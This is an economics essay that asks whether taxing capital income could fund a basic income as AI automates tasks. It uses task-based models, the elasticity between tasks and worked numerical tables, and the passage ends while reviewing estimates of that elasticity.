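# Can a Tax on Capital Income Fund a Basic Income? Automation, the Elasticity Between Tasks, and the Tax Base

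## The funding question and the task model of automation

A basic income is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test or work requirement. One proposal, which has gained attention with the spread of artificial intelligence, is to fund it with a tax on capital income, meaning the profits, interest, rents and dividends that go to the owners of machines, buildings, software and land. If machines take over more of the work, a larger share of national income may go to their owners, and a tax on that income can return some of it to everyone.

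The definition comes from the Basic Income Earth Network, which in July 2026 also published Hogg's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026), a news report on a June essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, considers the case in which AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, and names two ways to finance a basic income: taxes on "relevant companies" and a higher capital gains tax. Amodei bases both on the claim that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity". Anthropic's own framework, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is more guarded. In it, the company states that unprecedented unemployment would call for new sources of tax revenue, but admits to being less certain of the right answers. Public ownership is an alternative to a tax. Fortune (2026)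 reported that Senator Bernie Sanders met Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, about the idea that the public should own part of the AI business.

Growth does not automatically bring in enough tax revenue. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled the 27 EU economies using 2023 data and raised the share of tasks that capital performs by 5 percentage points in the market sector and 2.5 in public services. Output grew by 12%, but at unchanged tax rates the government deficit rose by nearly one percentage point of value added, because income moved from labour to capital, which European states tax more lightly. This result assumes that public services grow along with demand for them. When Bastani and colleagues froze services in real terms, the deficit fell by 1.5 points. Their model covers existing budgets and does not include a basic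 income, but it implies that Amodei's claim depends on tax systems and spending rules as much as on growth.

### What a basic income costs

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, uses a transfer worth 11% of GDP as a yardstick. In the United States that is about $12,000 a year for each adult: some 267 million adults make the bill $3.2 trillion, against a 2024 GDP of roughly $29 trillion. If $P$ is the yearly payment, $N$ the number of adults and $Y$ GDP, then the transfer share, the cost of the basic income as a fraction of GDP, is

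$$b = \frac{P \times N}{Y} = \frac{P}{Y/N}.$$

The transfer's share of GDP is therefore the payment divided by GDP per adult, which is about $109,000 at these figures. Each extra $1,000 a year per adult adds roughly 0.9% of GDP to the cost.

The federal poverty guideline for a person living alone was $15,060 in 2024, and a payment at that level would have cost 13.8% of GDP. A payment costing 11% of GDP would therefore leave a person living alone with no other income below the poverty line. The 11% is also a gross cost, before subtracting any benefits that a basic income might replace.

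The 11% yardstick changes slowly if the payment keeps up with prices, since then only real growth per adult can lower the share. Real GDP grew by 2.1% in 2025, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025*, and at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Growth since 2024 has lowered the cost of an inflation-proof $12,000 to about 10.5% of GDP, so 11% is still a fair round number. The cost of a payment frozen in dollars falls much faster as a share of GDP, but inflation reduces what recipients can buy with it. In the second quarter of 2026, GDP in current dollars grew at an annual rate of 8.0%, while prices rose at a rate of 5.8% by BEA's estimate.

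### The simplest funding condition

Let capital's share, $s_K$, be the part of total output that goes to the owners of capital, and let the capture rate, $\tau$, be the fraction of capital income that the state actually collects, through taxes or through ownership. The tax pays for the basic income when

$$b = \tau \times s_K, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_K = \frac{b}{\tau}.$$

With $b = 11\%$ and a capture rate of one third, capital's share has to be 33% of output. The table gives the capital share needed for three sizes of payment, at capture rates starting from 15%, which is roughly the rate Nayebi uses for the US today.

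| Yearly payment per adult | Transfer share | Capture 15% | Capture 25% | Capture one third | Capture 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about $5,500 | 5% | 33% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| $12,000 | 11% | 73% | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| $15,060 | 13.8% | 92% | 55% | 41% | 28% |

*Machines as Engines of Growth* (Zeira 2005) puts capital's share at around one third over the last two centuries. An economy with that share and a capture rate of one third already satisfies the condition without AI. At a capture rate of 15%, the same economy raises 5% of GDP, which is less than half the cost of a $12,000 basic income, and the government already spends that money on something else. On this arithmetic, a state can fund a basic income by collecting more of today's capital income or by waiting for capital's share to rise, but at present capture rates the share would have to rise a great deal. Even this condition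 is lenient, because part of capital's share goes to replacing worn-out machines and a rising share shrinks the wages that governments tax today.

If the basic income is a fixed percentage of GDP, growth raises revenue and the cost of the payments in proportion, so GDP drops out of the condition and only capital's share and the capture rate matter. If the payment instead has fixed purchasing power, growth makes it much easier to fund. Doubling real GDP per adult would reduce the cost of a $12,000 payment from 11% of GDP to 5.5%, which a capture rate of one third can cover with a capital share of about 17%. Amodei's claim is much easier to defend for this kind of payment. But the payment would also halve relative to average output per adult, so recipients would fall behind everyone else.

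### Zeira's model: when a machine replaces a worker

To say whether automation raises capital's share of income, we need a model of automation. Economists mostly use the one in Zeira's *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998), which was written to explain why output per person differs so much and so persistently between countries, not to study taxes. David Champernowne had worked on an earlier version of the idea in the early 1960s, but the 1998 paper placed it in a full model of growth, as Nakamura and Zeira recount in *Automation and Unemployment* (2018).

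The economy makes its final output from many intermediate goods, which later writers call tasks. At first people do every task, with some tools. Then somebody invents a machine for one of them. The machine saves labour, but it ties up more capital than the tools did, so a firm has to decide whether it is worth buying. In the 2005 paper Zeira writes the decision down like this. Making one unit of task $i$ by hand takes $l(i)$ units of labour and $k(i)$ units of capital. Making it by machine takes $m(i)$ units of capital and no labour. If $w$ is the wage and $R$ the yearly cost of using one unit of capital, a firm switches only when

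$$R\,m(i) \le R\,k(i) + w\,l(i), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \frac{m(i)-k(i)}{l(i)} \le \frac{w}{R}.$$

The left side of the second inequality is the extra capital the machine needs for each unit of labour it saves, and the right side is the wage relative to the cost of capital.

Suppose a job done by hand takes 100 hours of labour a year and $1,000 worth of tools, while a machine that does the same job costs $11,000. If capital costs 15% a year, the tools cost $150 a year and the machine costs $1,650. The two methods cost the same when the wage is $15 an hour. At $30 an hour, doing the job by hand costs $3,150 a year, $1,500 more than using the machine. At $5 an hour, it costs $650, so a firm has no reason to buy the machine even though the technology is available.

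Mechanising a task raises its output, which gives workers in the remaining tasks more to work with. They become more productive and their wages rise, which makes the next machine worth buying. In a country with low productivity, wages may never rise high enough for this process to begin. The 1998 paper therefore finds that only highly productive countries adopt labour-saving machines, and that adopting them widens the gap between those countries and the rest. In the 2005 paper, Zeira points to a similar lead before industrialisation. Between 1500 and 1820, income per person grew by more than 60% in Western Europe, Japan and the countries that Western Europeans settled, and by 7% elsewhere. This is compatible with the model, though Zeira offers it as a preliminary reading.

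American farms, which took half a century to replace horses with tractors, provide closer evidence. Manuelli and Seshadri (2013) found that a simple growth model without special frictions accounts for the delay from 1910 to 1960. Tractors kept improving, and horses, which needed more labour, became relatively unprofitable only when wages rose.

The base of a tax on capital income depends on which tasks firms have found it profitable to automate, and that set can lag well behind what machines are able to do. The adoption rule is also a reason to doubt that falling wages would accompany ever faster automation, since low wages make it less profitable to replace workers with machines.

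### Why capital's share can equal the automated share

Call the fraction of tasks that capital does the automated share, $\beta$. In the simplest form of Zeira's model, capital's share of output is exactly $\beta$. The reason is a particular assumption about how tasks combine:

$$\log Y = \int_0^1 \log y(i)\, di,$$

where $y(i)$ is the quantity of task $i$. Under this formula a 1% increase in any task raises output by the same amount as a 1% increase in any other. One more unit of task $i$ adds $Y/y(i)$ to output, and competitive firms buy each task up to the point where its price $p(i)$ equals what one more unit adds. So $p(i) = Y/y(i)$, and therefore

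$$p(i)\,y(i) = Y \quad \text{for every task } i.$$

The economy spends the same amount on every task, whatever its price. Capital earns the spending on automated tasks, $\beta Y$, and labour earns the remaining $(1-\beta)Y$. Bastani and colleagues apply the same reasoning to each of their two sectors. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, allow tasks to differ in importance, so $\beta$ becomes the combined weight of the automated tasks rather than the fraction of tasks that are automated.

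Let machine productivity, $Z$, be how much of an automated task one unit of capital produces, and let $K$ and $L$ be the stocks of capital and labour. Spread evenly over their tasks, they give

$$Y = \left(\frac{ZK}{\beta}\right)^{\beta}\left(\frac{L}{1-\beta}\right)^{1-\beta}.$$

In a small example economy, ten equally important tasks produce $1,000 of output, and machines do three of them. Each task brings in $100, so capital earns $300. At a capture rate of one third, the tax raises $100, but a basic income at 11% of output costs $110, which leaves the fund $10 short.

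If machines become twice as productive while the amount of capital stays the same, output rises by a factor of $2^{0.3}$, to about $1,231. Automated tasks get cheaper and firms buy proportionally more of them, so capital still earns 30%. The tax now raises $123, which covers the old $110 payment but not 11% of the new output, which is $135. The gap in dollars has widened. If machines also take over a fourth task, capital's share rises to 40%, and the same capture rate raises 13.3% of output, enough for either version of the payment. In this form of the model, whether the tax can fund a basic income that keeps pace with GDP depends on how many tasks capital takes over, not on how productive machines are at the tasks they already do.

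### The elasticity between tasks

All of this rests on spending per task staying equal, and spending stays equal only because of a hidden assumption about how buyers react to prices. The elasticity between tasks, $\sigma$, measures that reaction: how readily the economy shifts from tasks that get dearer to tasks that get cheaper. For any two tasks,

$$\frac{y(i)}{y(j)} = \left(\frac{p(i)}{p(j)}\right)^{-\sigma}.$$

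If task $i$ becomes 1% cheaper relative to task $j$, the economy uses about $\sigma$% more of it relative to $j$. The logarithmic formula above is the case $\sigma = 1$.

A restaurant needs both cooking and washing-up. If a new machine halves the cost of washing a plate, the restaurant still washes about as many plates as before. It spends about half as much on washing-up, so a larger share of its budget goes to the cooks. Its elasticity between the two tasks is close to zero. Commuters who can take either the bus or the train have an elasticity above one. If bus fares halve, many of them switch from the train, and total spending on buses may well go up.

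When the relative price of a task halves, the effect on relative spending depends on the elasticity between tasks, $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the economy buys 1.41 times as much of the task relative to others, and relative spending on it falls to 71% of its earlier level. With $\sigma = 1$, the economy buys twice as much and relative spending does not change. With $\sigma = 2$, it buys four times as much and relative spending doubles. Capital earns what the economy spends on automated tasks, so cheaper machine work enlarges the tax base if $\sigma$ is above one and shrinks it if $\sigma$ is below one.

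### The fixed saving rate

The other ingredient is where the capital comes from. Aghion and colleagues use the same shortcut in all their models, and Nayebi uses it too: a constant fraction $s$ of output goes into new capital every year, whatever return it earns and whatever tax the owners pay. If a fraction $\delta$ of existing capital wears out each year, then

$$K_{t+1} = sY_t + (1-\delta)K_t.$$

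When output grows steadily at a rate $g_Y$, capital ends up growing at the same rate, so $K_{t+1} = (1+g_Y)K_t$. Putting that into the equation and rearranging gives the long-run capital-output ratio, the capital stock divided by a year's output:

$$\frac{K}{Y} = \frac{s}{g_Y + \delta}.$$

For example, an economy that invests 20% of output, loses 5% of its capital a year and grows at 2% ends up with capital worth $0.20/0.07$, or about 2.9, years of output. If output kept growing at 2%, closing half of any gap from this long-run ratio would take about ten years. In practice it takes longer, because new capital also raises output. A tax on capital income has no effect on the ratio or the speed of adjustment, because the model holds the saving rate constant. That assumption is doubtful when the state takes a third of capital income, since people may save less. In their main model, Bastani and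 colleagues instead assume that firms can rent as much capital as they like at a fixed world price, so the amount of capital changes with every change in technology.

With $\sigma = 1$, capital's share is $\beta$ whatever the saving rule, but the saving rule does affect growth. Suppose general productivity, which multiplies the output formula above, improves at rate $g$. This raises output, part of the extra output becomes new capital, and the new capital raises output again. Aghion and colleagues give the long-run growth rate of output per worker as $g/(1-\beta)$. With $g$ at 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when machines do a third of the tasks, 2% when they do half and 3% when they do two thirds. A capture rate of one third raises 11%, 17% and 22% of GDP in these three cases.

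This is the best case for Amodei's claim. The spread of machines to more tasks both speeds up growth and makes a larger part of the economy taxable as capital income. But the historical record counts against it. Machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, but Aghion and colleagues object that growth rates and capital shares were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century. Zeira concedes the point. In the basic version of the 2005 model, labour's share falls to zero, which has not happened in two centuries of industrialisation, so Zeira adds services that no machine can perform. If those services make up two thirds of consumption, labour's share settles at 60%.

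Later work also lets $\sigma$ differ from one. Aghion and colleagues assume it is below one, so capital's share depends on both capital per worker and how many tasks capital performs.

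## How the elasticity between tasks sets capital's share

Capital's share equals the automated share only when the elasticity is one. Otherwise, it also depends on how cheap and plentiful machine work is. Technology can then change the base of a capital-income tax either by letting machines take over tasks that people used to do or by making machines better at the tasks they already do. When the elasticity is below one, these two changes move capital's share in opposite directions.

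### Two formulas for capital's share

With a constant elasticity $\sigma$ between tasks, output is

$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 y(i)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\, di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. As $\sigma$ approaches one, it becomes the logarithmic formula of Zeira's model. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, output comes to depend only on the task the economy produces least of.

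Suppose again that firms spread capital evenly over the automated tasks and labour evenly over the rest, and that one unit of labour makes one unit of a task. Each automated task then yields $ZK/\beta$, and each of the others yields $L/(1-\beta)$. Putting these quantities into the integral and collecting the powers of $\beta$ gives

$$Y = \left[\beta^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}(ZK)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\beta)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

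Aghion and colleagues derive the same function with $Z$ equal to one. The even spread is assumed for convenience. In *Modeling Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) let machines and workers be better at some tasks than at others and still derive a function of this form.

Competitive firms pay for a unit of capital what one more unit adds to output. Call this rental price $r$ (it is the $R$ of Zeira's adoption rule). Differentiating the function with respect to $K$ gives

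$$r = \beta^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\, Z^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\left(\frac{Y}{K}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}},$$

and multiplying by $K/Y$ gives capital's share in terms of quantities:

$$s_K = \frac{rK}{Y} = \beta^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\left(Z \times \frac{K}{Y}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}.$$

The factor $\beta^{1/\sigma}$ reflects how widely machines have spread. The bracket is machine productivity times the capital-output ratio, so it measures machine work per unit of output. Its exponent is negative when $\sigma$ is below one, zero at one and positive above one. More machine work per unit of output therefore reduces capital's share when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, and increases it when they are easy to substitute.

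The same share can be written in terms of prices. One unit of an automated task takes $1/Z$ units of capital, so it costs $r/Z$. If the price of output is one, buyers use $Y p^{-\sigma}$ of a task that costs $p$, and they spend $p \times Y p^{-\sigma} = p^{1-\sigma}\,Y$ on it. Adding up over the automated tasks gives

$$s_K = \beta\left(\frac{r}{Z}\right)^{1-\sigma}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the fraction of tasks that are automated, and $(r/Z)^{1-\sigma}$ is the ratio of spending on one automated task to average spending per task. If machines do half the tasks and spending on each of those tasks is 40% of the average, capital's share is 20%.

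The two formulas always give the same number, but the quantity formula is easier to use when the capital stock is given, as it is over a few years, and the price formula is easier when the price of capital is fixed, as Bastani and colleagues assume. In an appendix that lets $\sigma$ differ from one, they find that labour's share likewise depends on the wage and the cost of capital as well as on the automated share.

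### More automated tasks or better machines

Dividing capital's share by labour's share removes output from the quantity formula:

$$\frac{s_K}{1-s_K} = \left(\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\left(\frac{ZK}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}.$$

With capital and labour fixed, a higher automated share raises the first bracket at any elasticity. Higher machine productivity raises $ZK/L$, and the effect on capital's share depends on the exponent. A warehouse automates a task when it buys robots to pack boxes that people used to pack. If it replaces its conveyor belts with faster ones, it is improving its machines, and no worker loses a task. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this second change the deepening of automation.

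Take an economy with four units of capital and one unit of labour, where one unit of capital produces one unit of an automated task. Let $\sigma$ be 0.5, the baseline value that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe as a common choice in research on tasks. At this elasticity the production function is short:

$$\frac{1}{Y} = \frac{\beta^2}{ZK} + \frac{(1-\beta)^2}{L}.$$

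When machines do half the tasks, the right side is $0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125$, so output is 3.20. The machine term, 0.0625, is 20% of that sum, which is capital's share. Labour gets the other 80%, a wage of 2.56. The table repeats the calculation for higher automated shares, and then for machines four times as productive with the automated share held at 50%. The last two columns apply a capture rate of one third and compare the revenue with a basic income costing 11% of GDP.

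| Automated share | Machine productivity | Output | Capital's share | Wage | Revenue, % of output | Pays for 11%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3.20 | 20% | 2.56 | 6.7% | no |
| 60% | 1 | 4.00 | 36% | 2.56 | 12.0% | yes |
| 70% | 1 | 4.71 | 58% | 1.99 | 19.2% | yes |
| 80% | 1 | 5.00 | 80% | 1.00 | 26.7% | yes |
| 50% | 4 | 3.76 | 6% | 3.54 | 2.0% | no |

The tax starts to cover the basic income when machines do about 58% of the tasks and capital's share reaches 33%. Raising the machines' share of tasks from 50% to 60% increases output by a quarter and nearly doubles revenue as a fraction of output. Making machines four times as good increases output by 18% but cuts that fraction by more than two thirds. So whether fast growth creates the tax base, as Amodei claims, depends in this economy on where the growth comes from.

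Fixing the payment's purchasing power does not help here, because better machines reduce revenue in absolute terms too. Capital earned 0.64 units of output before the improvement and 0.22 after it, so the tax brings in 0.07 units instead of 0.21, while 11% of the original output is 0.35. The general rule follows from the quantity formula. With the capital stock fixed, a 1% improvement in machines changes capital's total income by

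$$\frac{s_K - (1-\sigma)}{\sigma}\ \%.$$

Capital's total income rises only if its share is already above $1-\sigma$. That threshold is 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 10% at 0.9, and capital's share in most economies is well above 10%.

Owners of capital would be better off as a group if nobody improved the machines. But each firm takes task prices as given and profits from a cheaper method, and competition then passes the saving on to buyers. Workers gain most because their tasks are now the scarce ones.

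The wage in the table rises and then falls as machines do more of the tasks. Automation takes tasks away from workers, which lowers the demand for labour, but it also raises output, which increases the demand for the tasks that remain. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these the displacement effect and the productivity effect. In the example, the two effects cancel out as automation goes from 50% to 60% of tasks. The wage peaks between those two rows, at about 2.62, when machines do 55% of the tasks and labour's share is 72%.

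Economists disagree about which side of the wage peak real economies are on. Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that, in a competitive economy, the labour share at which wages peak depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that labour's share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so further automation should raise wages there. But in a numerical example by Acemoglu and Restrepo, with $\sigma$ at 0.7 and equally productive machines and workers, automation lowers wages whenever the capital-output ratio is between 2 and 6.5, and the US ratio is about 3. This example is only illustrative. Autor and Kausik's estimate is based on data, but it also relies on a model in which labour's share and capital per worker are most of what we need to know to predict how automation affects wages.

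The pattern in the table is mildly reassuring for a basic income, because the tax raises a lot of revenue when automation goes far enough to push wages down. When machines simply get better, the tax raises little, but wages rise by 38%.

### Why cheaper machine work can earn less

The mechanism behind the last row is Baumol's cost disease. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while industries with slow productivity growth, including many services, take up more of it. Aghion and colleagues build the same effect into the task model, where automated tasks behave like farming and tasks that only people can do behave like services.

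In the example, the fourfold improvement raises the output of each automated task from 8 to 32, while each human task still yields 2. Automated output therefore rises from four times human output to sixteen times. With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers will take that much more machine work only if its relative price falls by a factor of sixteen, from one sixteenth of the price of a human task to one 256th. Because the relative price falls by more than the relative quantity rises, spending on automated tasks falls from 25 cents to about 6 cents for every dollar spent on human tasks.

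Computers may be a real case of an elasticity below one. Jones and Tonetti point out that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US private business income that goes to owners of computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. They take this as what such an elasticity would predict. Accounting might explain some of the decline. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, warn that when firms rent computing through cloud subscriptions, national accounts record part of it as a running cost rather than as use of capital. But the error would have to be large to hide a tax base that had grown anywhere near as fast as computing power.

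The same fourfold improvement has a different effect at higher elasticities. The next table holds capital at four units, labour at one unit and the automated share at 50%, and varies only $\sigma$.

| Elasticity | Output, before and after | Capital's share, before and after | Wage, before and after | Revenue at one-third capture, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.20, 3.76 | 20%, 6% | 2.56, 3.54 | 6.7%, 2.0% |
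| 1 | 4.00, 8.00 | 50%, 50% | 2.00, 4.00 | 16.7%, 16.7% |
| 2 | 4.50, 12.50 | 67%, 80% | 1.50, 2.50 | 22.2%, 26.7% |

At an elasticity of two, buyers shift so much of their spending to cheap machine work that capital's share rises to 80%, even though no more tasks are automated. Output also grows far more, because the economy can rely more on the tasks machines do well. At 0.5, human tasks limit output, which could not exceed 4 even with infinitely productive machines.

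When the elasticity is below one, whether the tax base shrinks depends on how fast the automated share of tasks grows compared with machine productivity. From the formula for relative shares, capital's share stays constant if the ratio of automated to human tasks, $\beta/(1-\beta)$, grows in proportion to $Z^{1-\sigma}$. At an elasticity of 0.5, that ratio must double when machines become four times as productive. Machines that did half of all tasks would then have to do two thirds to keep capital's share at 20%. To fund the basic income at one-third capture, they would have to do about 74% of tasks, compared with 58% before the improvement.

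Aghion and colleagues describe a race between automation and the Baumol effect. They don't predict which will win, because the outcome depends on details of how firms invent automation that nobody knows well enough to specify. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models one such process, in which data make machines more productive, and finds that capital's share rises over time at both low and high elasticities. When tasks are hard to replace with one another, the spread of automation outweighs the Baumol effect. When they are easy to replace, the range of automated tasks shrinks, but capital's share still rises because the economy has more capital.

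### How automation spreads capital thinner

Aghion and colleagues also show that, when $\sigma$ is below one, automation has the same effect as better workers combined with a smaller stock of capital, a result they call surprising. The production function can be rearranged so that the automated share, $\beta$, appears only in the multipliers on capital and labour. With $Z$ equal to one, capital's multiplier is $\beta^{1/(\sigma-1)}$ and labour's is $(1-\beta)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$. When $\sigma$ is below one, the exponent is negative, so automating more tasks lowers capital's multiplier and raises labour's. At an elasticity of 0.5, moving from 50% to 80% automation cuts capital's multiplier from 4 to about 1.6 and raises labour's from 4 to 25.

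This happens because the same capital is spread over more tasks. In the example, each automated task gets 8 units of capital when machines do half the tasks, and 5 when they do 80%. Labour is concentrated on a fifth of the tasks instead of half, so each human task gets 5 units of labour instead of 2. When $\sigma$ is above one, the multipliers move the other way, because covering more tasks is then worth more than putting more into each one.

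Automation spreads capital more thinly across tasks, which is also why it raises capital's share when the elasticity is low. In the quantity formula, capital's share is then larger when effective capital is scarcer relative to output, and automation makes it scarcer. Better machines make effective capital more abundant, so they lower capital's share.

Jones and Tonetti find signs of this thinning in data on US private business. Between 1950 and 2023, the multiplier on labour grew by 2.4% a year and the multiplier on capital fell by 1.2% a year, although machines plainly improved. A general loss of efficiency could also lower capital's multiplier, but it would lower labour's too, whereas automation moves the two in opposite directions, as happened here.

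Spreading capital over more tasks does not always pay. Aghion and colleagues give the condition for automation to raise output, and with machine productivity included it is

$$\frac{ZK}{\beta} > \frac{L}{1-\beta}.$$

Automating another task raises output only if the economy is producing more of each automated task than of each human task, because the change then shifts work from the scarce input to the plentiful one. In the 80% row of the first table, the two quantities are equal at 5. Output peaks there at 5.00, and automating 90% of tasks would reduce it to 4.71. Jones has since added a note to the chapter that the condition also applies when the elasticity is above one.

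No firm would go past that point anyway. In the 80% row a unit of labour and a unit of capital both cost 1.00 and both make one unit of a task, so nobody saves money by switching. This is Zeira's adoption rule again. However many tasks machines are technically able to do, firms in this economy stop at

$$\beta = \frac{ZK}{ZK+L},$$

and capital's share at that point equals $\beta$, at any elasticity. With four units of capital and one of labour, 80% is the ceiling. It comes from how much capital the economy has and how productive that capital is, and a machine able to do everything would not raise it.

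At the ceiling, the two kinds of progress can't be neatly separated. If machines can already do more tasks than firms find worth automating, better machines make more tasks worth automating, which raises capital's share. A fourfold improvement would raise the ceiling from 80% to 94%. American farms were in this position when tractors replaced horses, although a tractor replaced another kind of capital as well as labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo rule this case out by assuming that machines are strictly cheaper at every task they can do. Whether better AI would raise or lower capital's share at a low elasticity therefore depends partly on whether people still do their tasks because no machine can do them or because the machines cost more.

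Capital's share also depends on how much capital accumulates. The first table holds capital at four units, so it exaggerates automation's effect on capital's share. As the automated share goes from 50% to 80%, the rental price of capital climbs from 0.16 to 1.00, which is a strong reason to build more machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that automation encourages investment, and that with $\sigma$ below one the added capital partly restores labour's share. By the price formula, if capital grows until its rental price is back at 0.16, an economy with 80% automation has a capital share of $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.16}$, or 32%, instead of 80%, and a wage of 11.56 instead of 1.00.

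Revenue at one-third capture is then 10.7% of output, just short of the 11% needed. Machines would have to do about 83% of tasks to close the gap, compared with 58% when capital was fixed. But output has reached 17, more than five times its starting level, so a payment with fixed purchasing power would be easy to afford. Producing that much requires 34 units of capital, more than eight times the original stock, which would take a long time and a great deal of saving to build.

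### Models that treat AI as one more input

In many models of AI, no tasks move from labour to capital. These models add AI to the production function as another kind of capital, alongside labour, and represent progress as more, better or cheaper AI. When the elasticity is below one, this reverses the sign of the main result, so more AI reduces capital's share.

Acemoglu and Restrepo wrote their paper largely to argue against treating automation as just more productive capital. They show that, under this assumption, automation lowers labour's share only when the elasticity between capital and labour is above one, and it can never lower the wage. They find neither prediction plausible, citing their own evidence that industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the areas of the United States that used them most. In the terms used here, machine productivity $Z$ can change in such a model,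 but the automated share $\beta$ is fixed.

Bontadini and colleagues set out the one-input case in a single equation. If $s_{AI}$ is the income share of AI capital, $s_L$ the share of labour, $w$ the wage and $r_{AI}$ the rental price of AI capital, then

$$\ln\frac{s_{AI}}{s_L} = \text{constant} + (\sigma-1)\ln\frac{w}{r_{AI}}.$$

Cheaper AI raises the relative wage $w/r_{AI}$, so AI's share rises when $\sigma$ is above one and falls when it is below. Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity between AI and labour, which can differ from the elasticity between tasks. When firms can move tasks from people to machines as prices change, capital and labour are easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. Bontadini and colleagues use the equation as a diagnostic and warn against relying on two inputs alone for policy analysis, since AI also needs investment in reorganising firms before it yields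 returns.

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, proves the matching result for labour's share, which falls with more AI capital if $\sigma$ is above one and rises if $\sigma$ is below one. The wage rises with AI capital as long as $\sigma$ is below one divided by the income share of ordinary capital, or about 3 when that share is a third. With $\sigma$ set at 2, a 10% increase in AI capital raises output by 1.4% and the wage by 0.35%, and lowers labour's share by about 1%. Capital's gain in this calibration comes entirely from the choice of 2, which Yango acknowledges is higher than most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, AI would shrink the tax base in the same model.

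In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) estimate an elasticity of 0.89 between AI capital and a bundle of skilled labour and equipment. They use computers and peripherals as a stand-in for AI over the years before good AI data exist. The estimate is close enough to one that whether it falls above or below one matters little for revenue. By the equation above, halving the price of AI would reduce its income relative to the rest of the bundle by only about 7%.

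Luduvice and Pinheiro's simulations also come close to Aghion and colleagues' condition, in a different way. Halving the price of AI capital raises long-run output by 1%. Doubling the weight of AI in production, which they say can be read as AI performing more tasks, lowers output by 1.9%, because the economy then relies heavily on scarce AI capital. They value the US stock of AI capital at $625 billion in 2024, less than 5% of the stock of structures. When both changes happen together, output hardly moves. In the task model, firms would not automate where capital was that scarce, so imposing the change in weights probably overstates the harm. The simulations still show how the use of AI can grow faster than the capital available to support it.

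Nayebi's threshold for an AI-funded basic income comes from a task-based model that holds the share of automatable tasks fixed. The model represents AI progress as an increase in a capability parameter, so progress makes machines better at those tasks without automating new ones.

Evidence from individual firms favours models in which tasks move from labour to capital. Most studies reviewed in *Automation* (Restrepo 2023) find that labour's share falls at firms that adopt automation, even though some of the best-known estimates put the elasticity between capital and labour below one. A one-input model cannot produce both results, but a task model can. Suppose a firm automates 10% of the work its employees do and saves 30% on each automated task, with labour's share at 60% and an elasticity of 0.5. Displacement cuts labour's share by 10%. The automated tasks are now cheaper, so they take up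 less of the firm's costs, which by Restrepo's formula raises labour's share by $(1-0.5) \times 0.6 \times 0.3 \times 10\%$, or 0.9%. The net fall is about 9%. A larger cost saving offsets more of the displacement, but never all of it.

Restrepo is more cautious about whole economies. Automation at some firms raises wages elsewhere and moves business from one industry to another, and these effects make it harder to tell whether the national labour share rises or falls. A treasury planning to rely on taxing capital income would need the national figure.

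## How large the elasticity is and where it leads capital's share

How much a treasury should worry about better machines depends on how far the elasticity between tasks is below one, but nobody observes that elasticity directly. National accounts record how much capital and labour firms use and what they pay for each, but not how much of each task the economy buys. Nearly all published estimates are therefore of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how much more capital per worker firms use when wages rise relative to the cost of capital.

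### Why the published estimates are an upper bound

Capital per worker follows from the price formula for capital's share and its counterpart for labour:

$$\frac{K}{L} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\; Z^{\sigma-1}\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)^{\sigma}.$$

If the automated share $\beta$ stays fixed, a 1% rise in the relative wage $w/r$ raises capital per worker by $\sigma$%, so the two elasticities are equal. But in Zeira's model, firms automate because labour becomes more expensive. A rise in $w/r$ therefore also raises $\beta$, and capital per worker rises by more than $\sigma$%.

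If the elasticity between tasks, $\sigma$, is 0.3 and the relative wage rises 10%, firms use about 3% more capital per worker when the set of automated tasks stays the same. If they also automate a few more tasks, and this adds another 4%, an economist who sees only the totals finds a 7% rise and reports an elasticity of 0.7. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour as a ceiling on $\sigma$. The gap between the two is probably wider in studies that cover long periods, because firms have had more time to automate.

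### What the estimates are

Jones and Tonetti rely on three studies. In a meta-analysis, Gechert and colleagues (2022) found that published estimates average about 0.9, but that the figure falls to 0.3 after correcting for publication bias and weaknesses of method. Oberfield and Raval (2021) used the behaviour of individual plants to estimate 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing as a whole. Young (2025) fitted a production function with capital, labour and intermediate goods to US industry data and found 0.4 to 0.5.

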